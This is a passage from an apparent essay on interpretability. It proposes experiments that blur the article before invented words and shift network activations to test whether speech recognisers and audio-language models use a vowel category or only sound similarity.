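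An experimenter could adapt this test for a recogniser by blurring the article in a recording so that it could be "a" or "an", putting an invented word after it, and seeing which article appears in the transcript. The most informative words would begin with [w] and [u], which sound similar but take different articles, as in "a woob" and "an oob". A network that relies on similarity of sound should tend to write the same article before both, while one that applies the category should write different ones. Even then, the network might have learned which letters usually follow each article, so the experimenter would also need to shift the activations for the first sound of "teeb" towards those for vowels and check whether the article changes from "a" to "an".

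Reasoning in words is harder to test. A person who knows some phonetics and is told that a sound is a vowel can infer that the speaker's mouth was open and that the sound was not a stop. A recogniser that writes only letters cannot express such a conclusion. Audio-language models can, but they may have learned from text that vowels need an open mouth without connecting the word "vowel" to anything in a recording. A test would need a question whose answer depends on the sound itself, such as whether "a" or "an" goes before a recording of "eeb". A model might choose correctly without being able to define a vowel, as most English speakers do.
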